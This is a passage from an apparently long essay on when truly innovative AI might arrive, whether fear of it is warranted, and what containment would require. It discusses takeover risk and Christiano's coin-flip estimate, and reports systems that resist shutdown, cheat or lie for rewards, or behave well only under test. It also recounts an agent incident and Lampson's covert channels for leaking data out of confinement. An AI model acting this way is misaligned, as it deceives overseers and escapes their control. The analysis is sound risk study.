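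This is a good argument against treating a benchmark score as a measure of research ability. It is weaker against the loop, because METR found that Anthropic's speed-up comes mainly from AI that assists people, and assistance doesn't require long stretches of independent work. A flat result may also partly reflect researchers giving better models more awkward tasks. Naam's estimate is "five to ten times", while Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply a factor of less than two for the same quantity.

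Much of the remaining dispute is about whether AI research resembles mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cited in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that both fields reward trying many easy ideas with great persistence, so AI will improve at research as suddenly as it did at proofs. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training models on human preferences, made a similar prediction in lectures in November 2026 and expects much faster gains within a year or two. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. I think the comparison with mathematics is only half right, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing an idea about training may take weeks on scarce chips.

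Even a successful loop might not produce a truly innovative AI straight away. Cunningham and colleagues think research agents could plausibly become very good at raising benchmark scores while remaining poor at major breakthroughs and at what researchers call taste. They add that an agent trying to raise its score might still come across an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. Today's methods would then have produced the new principle that other researchers are looking for.

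### Designs that work on another principle

The case for a new principle usually starts from things that people do easily and language models do badly. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, admits that it is hard to say what these things have in common. It suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, finds each debatable, and concludes that something is missing but that it can't say what. A year later, Naam observed that the most powerful models still need far more training data than people and struggle to learn reliably from ongoing experience.

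Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system built around a world model. The system would take in something like video instead of text and predict an abstract description of what happens next, leaving out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. To act, it would predict the outcomes of several courses of action and choose the one that scored best on a built-in measure.

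Meta tested part of the idea in V-JEPA 2 (2025), training a model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. A robot arm could then use the model to plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that did not appear in the training data. This is impressive for so little robot data, but an experiment in moving cups gives little evidence about whether such a system would have new ideas in science.

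David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system trained on human data cannot get far beyond what humans know. They want agents that learn over months or years from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than a human rater's opinion. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million of its own. In a paper in *Nature* (2025), Silver and colleagues also had a population of agents find their own learning rule, a small example of a machine contributing to the design of a different machine. The rule beat human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games.

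Their proposal is less of a break from current methods than LeCun's, because developers already use rewards to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The larger change is that the system would keep learning for as long as it was in use, so the results of tests run before release would be out of date a year later.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, describes the most radical departure in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He thinks that the human cortex runs a fairly simple general-purpose learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing, and that older parts of the brain steer it with innate drives such as hunger and curiosity. People invented language and science without examples to imitate, so a machine running the same algorithm could too. Nobody has built such a machine, and the main evidence that it is possible is the human brain. Because the algorithm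 would be simple and language models would not be a step towards it, Byrnes guesses that getting from a seemingly irrelevant demonstration to a superintelligence would take perhaps thirty person-years of research or less. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex works this way, and an algorithm that looks simple in outline may need many details that evolution took a long time to find.

Past claims about the limits of language models count against all three proposals. Critics have often said that language models could not acquire some ability without a new principle, and developers have often then produced that ability with more training. The leading score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months without any of the proposed designs. Supporters of these designs may still be right about efficiency, or about some ability that no benchmark measures. But they have no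 trend from which to predict the date of a discovery, so their view is compatible with a new kind of AI arriving next year or in fifty years.

### Reasons to expect it to take decades

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for many years that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data and lack stable internal models of the world, so larger networks will keep making basic errors. He favours hybrids that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules, and in September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra amounted to general intelligence. His criticism of the networks' reliability has proved more accurate than his forecasts. He published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, and systems released since then have done much that he thought was out of reach. An unreliable system can also be innovative if something else filters out its bad ideas.

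A shortage of resources could also delay progress, whatever networks are able to learn. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Five more years at 4.5 would multiply it about 1,800 times, and chips aren't getting cheaper nearly that fast. If better algorithms depend on ever larger training runs, progress will slow when investors, power stations or the wider economy cannot keep up. Local opposition is already having some effect, since at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic thinks a stall of this kind is unlikely because the curves have not flattened so far. But curves that end at a physical limit often show little sign of it beforehand. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12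 months, but said it was not confident of that.

A more philosophical objection is that "general intelligence" has no arrival date because it doesn't exist. François Chollet, whose ARC puzzles appeared in the previous section, argued in 2017 that every intelligence is specialised for some kind of problem. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, answers that most possible problems belong to universes that, unlike ours, have no regularity. Evolution did not prepare people for the Moon, but they can function there because it has enough in common with the Earth. I think MIRI is right on this point. Chollet's argument is a good reason to avoid forecasts of "general intelligence"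 that don't specify a test, but a system doesn't have to be good at every conceivable problem to have new ideas in both chemistry and engineering.

### What the forecasts are about

Published forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century. They look less contradictory when we also compare which event each forecast is for and what conditions it depends on.

| Forecast | Event | Condition or status | Date |
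|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | AI as good as the best programmers, then superintelligence | A scenario, not a median | March 2027, then the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game | Median, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A harder set, including a long adversarial conversation and assembling a model car | Median, July 2026 | October 2032 |
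| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrival before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The two Metaculus forecasts had similar numbers of participants, but their dates are four years apart because one set of tests is harder. AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, found a far larger gap in its 2023 survey. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two events should be close together, but the difference in wording put them 69 years apart.

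The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for general AI, but that date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. Their median chance of that happening was 80%. Someone who held both median opinions would put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 40%, so their median date without that assumption would be later than 2050. Comparing the institute's 2050 with Metaculus's 2032 therefore means comparing a conditional date for a very demanding event with a date for passing four tests.

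These differences explain much of the spread, but not all of it. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to speed up sharply once AI can do the research itself, and most of the institute's panel evidently does not. People also disagree about whether the *AI 2027* scenario is on schedule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as several months ahead of the scenario. Naam compares the scenario's forecast that AI would handle 11-hour tasks by July 2026 with OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes, and concludes that AI is behind the forecast by a factor of 44. The two comparisons measure different things, and neither is very exact.

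None of these forecasts is about truly innovative AI in the sense used here. A system could assemble the model car and pass the exams without ever having an original idea. Another could make discoveries in several sciences and still not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria because it failed at some office job. If anything, the later dates in the table are therefore too late for planning containment, which depends on when an innovative AI arrives.

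### How well people have predicted technology

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He had helped to write a program that proved theorems in logic, and he expected the same methods to work for everything else. They worked for problems with clear rules, but other tasks needed abilities like vision and common sense, which come so easily to people that researchers hadn't noticed how hard they would be for machines. Supporters of the feedback loop could be making a similar mistake if the parts of research that AI now does well are the easy ones.

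Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and was the world's leading expert on it, made the opposite mistake. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, since firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron releases more than one further neutron. Nobody then knew an element that would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and by the end of 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech, a reactor was running in Chicago.

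Two famous errors don't show how often predictions are wrong, and people remember these because they were so wrong. A fair test would score every prediction by a fixed rule, which is difficult when predictions are vague. In 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, rated his own predictions 86% accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

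Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These errors are a reason to move the later forecasts somewhat earlier. They don't justify a precise date, because forecasters who underestimate test scores can still overestimate what the scores mean, which was Simon's mistake.

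### Whether anyone would notice

The best-known measure of progress toward such AI is METR's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR built it. METR collected software tasks, ranging from single steps that take a few seconds to projects that could take an expert eight hours, and timed skilled people on them. It then ran models on the same tasks and estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. This puts very weak and very strong models on one scale, which ordinary benchmarks cannot do.

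For several years the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR published a revised version with longer tasks, in which the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Later estimates by others are around four months. *METR Time Horizons* takes this as confirmation that progress had sped up, but METR had also changed the tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

The trend gives a date only if someone decides what length of task counts as arrival. If it is a working year, about 2,000 hours, the length would have to double seven times from the 16 hours that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. That would take until late 2027 if each doubling took 89 days, until the middle of 2028 at four months, and until the spring of 2030 at seven months. Even then the model would succeed only half the time, on software tasks with a clear goal.

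The starting point is uncertain too. Anthropic quotes METR's figure of "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview, along with METR's remark that the model was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR has since said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Other tests have a similar problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations designed to be hard for years now last only months. METR could write longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

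Outsiders also see the evidence late. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed the public data in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that it was too early to tell. METR later dated the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, based partly on three internal models that the company had not released. For about a year, most of the people who could have known about the acceleration worked at Anthropic, whose own public report understated it.

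More openness would shorten that delay, but might not remove it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models a research process that can cross into self-amplification before any acceleration is visible, because the threshold concerns how much each improvement adds to the next, and the first few rounds add little. An AI built on Byrnes's principle might give even less warning, since its early versions would do badly on tests designed for language models. Boden also observed that people may need years to agree that a new idea is important. These practical obstacles are enough to make a late discovery likely, whether or not some theorists are right that the limits of computation make a superintelligence impossible to recognise even in principle. Limits on what a system can do would therefore have to be in place before anyone was sure they were necessary.

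## Whether fear of such a system would be warranted

People who ask whether it is right to fear something may want to know whether the fear fits its object, meaning that the thing is dangerous, or whether the fear is useful because frightened people take more care. In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson drew a related distinction between whether an emotion represents its object accurately and whether it is morally right to feel it. Yao disputes part of their paper but calls it "now-canonical". For example, envy of a friend's good luck can be accurate, since the friend has something enviable, and still be mean. It would be a fallacy to conclude from the meanness that the friend has nothing worth envying.

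Fear of AI may be bad for morale, or convenient for companies that want their products to seem powerful, but neither would show whether AI is dangerous. Nor does the fact that many people share the fear. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025) gives the example of monsters under the bed, which many children fear. Their fear is unwarranted because there are no monsters. Jonas, a German philosopher, thought that people with powerful technology should deliberately give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. That may be sensible policy, but a fear that someone adopts for its good effects isn't evidence of danger.

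Nobody can yet check whether a future system is dangerous, so it is more useful to ask whether present evidence warrants fear. In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter (2025) distinguishes warranted emotions from fitting ones with the example of someone who blamelessly but falsely believes she has won the lottery. Her joy is warranted, but it doesn't fit the facts. He describes danger as a probability of harm above zero and below one, and shows that it matters whether this probability is objective or depends on what a person knows. Suppose your broker calls to say that the market has crashed, and your phone dies before she can tell you about your own shares. Your money is already either lost or safe, so the objective probability of loss is one or zero, but it still makes sense to be afraid. Likewise, it may already be settled that a certain way of building AI is safe, and people who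 don't know this could still have good reason to worry.

Fear of a truly innovative AI is warranted, as the term is used here, if current evidence justifies giving a serious harm a probability too high to ignore. A probability above zero is not enough, because almost anything meets that condition. The fear should also be in proportion to the probability and severity of the harm.

### Weighing a loss without a known probability

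The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{probability of the harm} \times \text{size of the harm}$$

If the harm is the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people, a 1% chance means an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. At 50% the figure is 4 billion, and at one in a million it is 8,000. When no probability is well founded, the result mostly reflects whichever one the user chose. The problem is worse if the loss includes everyone who might otherwise be born in the future. The loss is then so large that any probability above zero seems to require action, and nobody can assign a probability of exactly zero even to monsters.

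The test is more useful in reverse, to find how high the probability of catastrophe would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose we value a life at $1 million, and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. If it costs $10 billion, it is worth buying if the probability is above about 1 in 80,000. If it costs $1 trillion, the probability has to be above about 1 in 800. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely therefore still has reason to pay for cheap precautions, but the case for drastic ones depends on a probability that nobody can supply. How much a precaution would reduce the risk is also a guess, and if it wouldn't reduce the risk at all, it isn't worth buying however likely catastrophe is.

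### The argument for fear

The main argument for a high probability has four premises:

1. The system could find means to its goals that people do not foresee.
2. Training does not settle what those goals are.
3. For most goals, it is useful to have more resources and to avoid shutdown.
4. People could not correct the system in time.

Together, the premises imply that the system might take control of things people depend on, to pursue a goal nobody intended, before anyone could stop it. Each premise is a matter of degree, so the argument can show at most that catastrophe is probable.

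#### Unforeseen means

The first premise is close to true by definition, because a system that never found unforeseen means would not be truly innovative. Critics instead object that a system could have an idea without being able to carry it out.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection in a 2025 essay. They divide the "slippery" concept of intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A system can be very capable and control nothing. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI's power are and should be outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a program that designs better drugs still has to wait for clinical trials.

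History gives some support to the view that intelligence alone does not bring power. People had brains much like ours for a hundred thousand years or more before they had much power over their surroundings, and that power came from tools and knowledge built up over generations. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power depended on his position in an organisation, but people can give an AI a position too, and already give agents passwords, budgets and permission to run programs. In computer security, capability is nearly the same as power, because a new way into a machine is also a way to control it.

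Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at many real tasks. They predicted, for instance, that it would not meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events. Scott Alexander, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savannah pushed human forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology doesn't set human ability, because people use tools, including AI, and improve as the tools do. This is a fair point when an AI competes with a person who also has AI, but it is less reassuring when the person uses one AI to supervise another that may have the same faults.

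The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accuses them of jumping from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. Her complaint is reasonable, and she thinks some of their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons. It does not undermine their distinction between capability and power, which means that the danger of an innovative AI depends heavily on what people connect it to.

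#### What training settles

Developers who train a system by reward can see how it behaves in training, but several different goals could produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues gave a simple example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to play a video game in which the character had to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so nobody could tell from the training scores whether the program had learned to get the coin or to go right. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It was as good as ever at jumping over obstacles, but it had learned the wrong goal.

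The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is much more general. It holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the thesis for the sake of argument but mentions two doubts about using it to predict what a real system will do. Much of our technology performs tasks while having desires in at most a loose sense, and smarter technology might do the same. And a system trained for a task is more likely to end up wanting to do that task than wanting something picked at random. The coin program supports the second point, because its goal was wrong but closely related to the right one.

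Christiano worries about systems whose goals are nearly right. He argues that present methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that these models increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A nearly right goal does little harm in a weak system, whose mistakes are easy to see. The difference between doing a task and scoring well on it matters far more when a system can find ways to score well that nobody has thought of. Training clearly influences a system's goals, but the evidence so far supports the premise that it doesn't fully determine them.

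#### Resources and shutdown

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* introduces the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. In its example, a visitor to a distant planet finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor doesn't know what the structure is for, but guesses that somebody built it, because moving power efficiently is useful for so many purposes.

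The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to AI in 2008. He argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would try to acquire resources and resist being switched off. More computing power would help it win, and it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom's list, in *Superintelligence* (2014), also includes keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking and developing better technology. He suggested that catastrophe might be the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence.

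A common reply is that machines have no wish to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear a takeover are projecting the psychology of ambitious men onto intelligence itself. Evolution gave us both brains and a taste for status, but an engineer can build one without the other. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in *Scientific American* in 2019 that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct. This answers the fear of a machine that wants to dominate, but Omohundro's robot has no such wish and is only trying to win at chess. Stuart Russell made the point to LeCun in an online debate that year, using the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun replied that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. That may be so, but safety then depends on whether developers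 can get the goals and safeguards right, rather than on machines lacking an instinct.

Gallow has a better objection, which is that an AI won't necessarily pursue resources just because they would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, yet few try to become one, because of the effort and the likelihood of failure. Gallow then supposes that we know nothing about an agent's goals, and so treats the value it places on each possible outcome as random. Every outcome has the same average value, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value. Between any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. If its only options are to seize a power station or leave it alone, it is as likely to do one as the other.

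Some biases appear when there are more options. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the values follow a bell curve, how much they can vary for an act *A* depends on

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that the act leads to outcome *W*. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores ½. The agent is more likely to love or hate an act with a high score, so such an act is more often the best on the menu, and more often the worst. The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

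The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees it will take the first prize. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes, and changing them leaves one. If each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will keep its desires two times in three. For a similar reason, it tends to choose acts that give it more choices later. Gallow shows that this differs from a bias towards survival. If a safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, the agent is more likely to play roulette. He found no general bias towards acquiring resources, and he concludes that the biases he did find give Bostrom's conclusion weak support at best.

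Other philosophers doubt part of what Gallow accepts. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. A counter-argument quoted on the paper's LessWrong page is that developers will probably build AIs that try to preserve their goals anyway, because people roughly do the same and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

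Gallow is convincing about an agent with random goals, but no developer is trying to build one. Developers train agents on long tasks, in which money, access and computing power often help and a shutdown means failure. The relevant evidence is how agents trained this way behave, and Gallow himself calls for more empirical work. The UN panel's report cited laboratory tests in which some present systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, but the tests don't show that such systems would also seize resources on a large scale. The premise is therefore plausible for many of the goals that developers train for, but unproven for "most goals".

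#### Correcting the system in time

A system with bad goals is much less frightening if people can notice the problem and retrain it. Bostrom and others have doubted that people could do this, partly because they expected an AI to improve itself very quickly. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this expectation rests on growth assumptions its defenders haven't supported. One of his reasons is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance in fields like chess and weather forecasting has risen roughly in a straight line. If every doubling of computing power adds the same number of chess rating points, a thousandfold increase adds only about ten times that number.

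Progress that forms a straight line on one scale can form a steep curve on another. In chess, a 400-point rating lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. Whether intelligence "explodes" depends partly on how people measure it, and control depends on what a system can do against the people supervising it.

*Rebooting the singularity* sets out two strategies for defending the singularity hypothesis against philosophers' recent criticisms. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety in a short time. Such changes are enough for the argument that fear is warranted, because a system could outpace a safety review that takes months without becoming vastly more intelligent than people. In a statement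 reprinted by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI warn of "a real risk" that capabilities accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have more time because they think the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. Companies, courts and regulators then have many opportunities to intervene. They also think that controlling an AI without aligning it is possible and not particularly hard. Their claim about deployment now has a clear counterexample, since the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in an internal test (Fortune, 2026). The company noticed and responded, however, so the incident doesn't show that correction always comes too late. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote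 that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

This is the most uncertain of the four premises. It is also the one people can do most about, by limiting what a system can reach and how fast it can act before somebody checks. The argument as a whole falls well short of showing that catastrophe is the default outcome. But none of its premises is far-fetched, and each has some evidence behind it, which is enough to warrant fear when the loss could be so large.

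### Whether novelty itself is a reason for fear

Safety evidence from one system may not apply to another. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests on a model without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate under the same conditions is below about 1 in 1,000. Those tests would provide very little evidence about a new kind of AI. Results can change a lot even between models of the same kind. On OpenAI's test for overstepping an authorised target, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than its successor. Assuming that the old result still held would have been far too pessimistic, and it is just as easy to be too optimistic about a new model.

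Knowing only that a system works on an unfamiliar principle removes a reason to think it safe, but does not give us a reason to think it harmful. Most new inventions do not threaten anybody's life. Uncertainty can still raise the expected loss. Suppose today's models had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing some disaster, and a new system were equally likely to have that same chance or a 1 in 100 chance. The new system's average risk would be about 1 in 200, some fifty times higher, but almost all of the increase would come from the 1 in 100 figure, which needs its own justification.

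Fear of a truly innovative AI would be justified partly because its behavior would be new. It may look for another way to complete a task after someone has blocked the usual one, which a battery does not do, however unfamiliar its chemistry. Such behavior is a reason for concern even in a direct descendant of today's models. A change in how the system is built is mainly a reason to test again and keep the limits tight in the meantime.

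### Estimates of the risk

Christiano, in his November 2026 lectures, put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, while people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest route, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also thinks the risk of a takeover within three years is high.

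His reasons go beyond the cheating he sees in current models. He expects AI to speed up AI research, which could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. Such agents might gain power through hacking, politics and persuasion, robots or new weapons. He thinks the Hugging Face incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. These differences are important because much of the critics' disagreement is about whether training would produce such an ambition.

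Christiano describes any such figure, including his own, as a subjective opinion, and he accepts that other people might say 10% or 90%. His estimate has no quantitative model behind it, and there are no similar past cases from which to work out a frequency, as an insurer can with house fires. It is the considered judgement of someone who has worked on the problem for years, for OpenAI and for the US government. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he was speaking only for himself.

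In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. The inconsistency suggests that many respondents were not reporting a settled estimate. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer. The survey shows that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond a few campaigners, but it doesn't establish that the chance is 5%.

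The same survey found wider concern about what people might do with AI. About 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Thorstad also points to more immediate problems, including deepfakes and election interference, according to ExpertFile's *Arguments against the singularity* (2024). In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can build a superintelligence but thinks their attempt may be harmful.

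James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, worries about concentrated power. In a *Noema* essay summarised in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he argues that if the public accepts superintelligence as inevitable, a small group of technologists will decide everyone's future. He notes that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. Their interests are a good reason to check what they say, but don't make their warnings false.

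Fears about how people would use such a system are compatible with fear of the system itself, but they don't assume that it would disobey its owner. The owner could give an obedient, innovative AI a bad goal, and it would still find means that nobody else had foreseen. Better alignment would not help the owner's victims, but limits on the system might, provided that the owner could not remove them.

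### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium with some strains that live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Nobody had any evidence either way, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen demonstrated a fairly simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, so many laboratories could soon do such work.

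In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxin genes or the DNA of tumour viruses. Laboratories appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. They recommended against doing the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

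The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed rules in 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from ordinary good practice on an open bench to airlocks and sealed cabinets. They added biological containment, using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. For one class of disabled strain, the rules allowed no more than 1 in 100 million bacteria to preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory.

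Biologists then tested the danger. In one experiment, reported in 1979, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria under the strictest containment. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other work suggested that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into one that could cause an epidemic. NIH relaxed its rules from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little special containment. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

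The fear of recombinant DNA was warranted in 1974, though it was probably out of proportion to the danger of most of the experiments. Biologists could describe how the harm might happen, they had no evidence that the risk was negligible, and a pause of some seven months would do far less damage than an epidemic of cancer. They also relaxed the limits when the evidence improved. Someone who wants the same approach to AI can accept that the fear may turn out to be excessive. But one scare that came to nothing doesn't show that the next one will, and NIH had leverage that no AI regulator has, because it paid for much of the research.

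The comparison with bacteria is also less apt for a system that plans. Bacteria can get past an obstacle only by accident or mutation, and biologists can estimate how often that happens. If a strain has two defects, and a bacterium has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of overcoming each, the chance that it overcomes both is 1 in 100 million. That calculation fails for a system that can study its barriers, because the system may find a single way past both and can learn from failed attempts. Bacteria also behave the same whether or not somebody is testing them, so a harmless result in mice was good evidence about the strain. An AI that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, which makes it much harder to know when it is safe to relax the limits.

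## What containment means and what it would require

Computer scientists began to study containment when people started running one another's programs on shared computers. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns, as a firm might with a rented tax program. The customer can stop the program from reading other files, but the program has to read the data it works on and may pass that data to its owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no trace.

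Lampson divided the ways a program can leak data into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can write and its owner can later read. Legitimate channels are meant to send the owner something, such as a bill, whose amount could encode a little of the data. Covert channels are paths that nobody built to carry information. For example, a program can make a shared computer busier or less busy, and another program can read the changes in speed as a message. A suitable code will get the message through even if the effect is tiny and noisy, though perhaps very slowly.

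The simplest rule is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed confining any program it calls that the customer doesn't trust, and letting the customer decide what goes into each remaining channel. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system would slow the program down or generate fake activity so that its visible load carried no message. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels this way seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance. Lampson had already suggested the less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting how many bits can get out.

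Lampson wanted to confine any program, including one that nobody had read. He treated confinement as a constraint that people impose on a program when it runs, so it does not depend on what kind of program it is. He did not promise that a confined program would still work. The same ideas apply to AI. But an AI can also do harm by changing something outside, even if it leaks no secrets, so a definition of containment has to cover every kind of effect.

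### The definition and three test cases

A container *C* holds a class of systems *S* within a permitted set of effects *P* if

$$\text{Effects}_C(s, x) \subseteq P \quad \text{for every system } s \text{ in } S \text{ and every input } x$$

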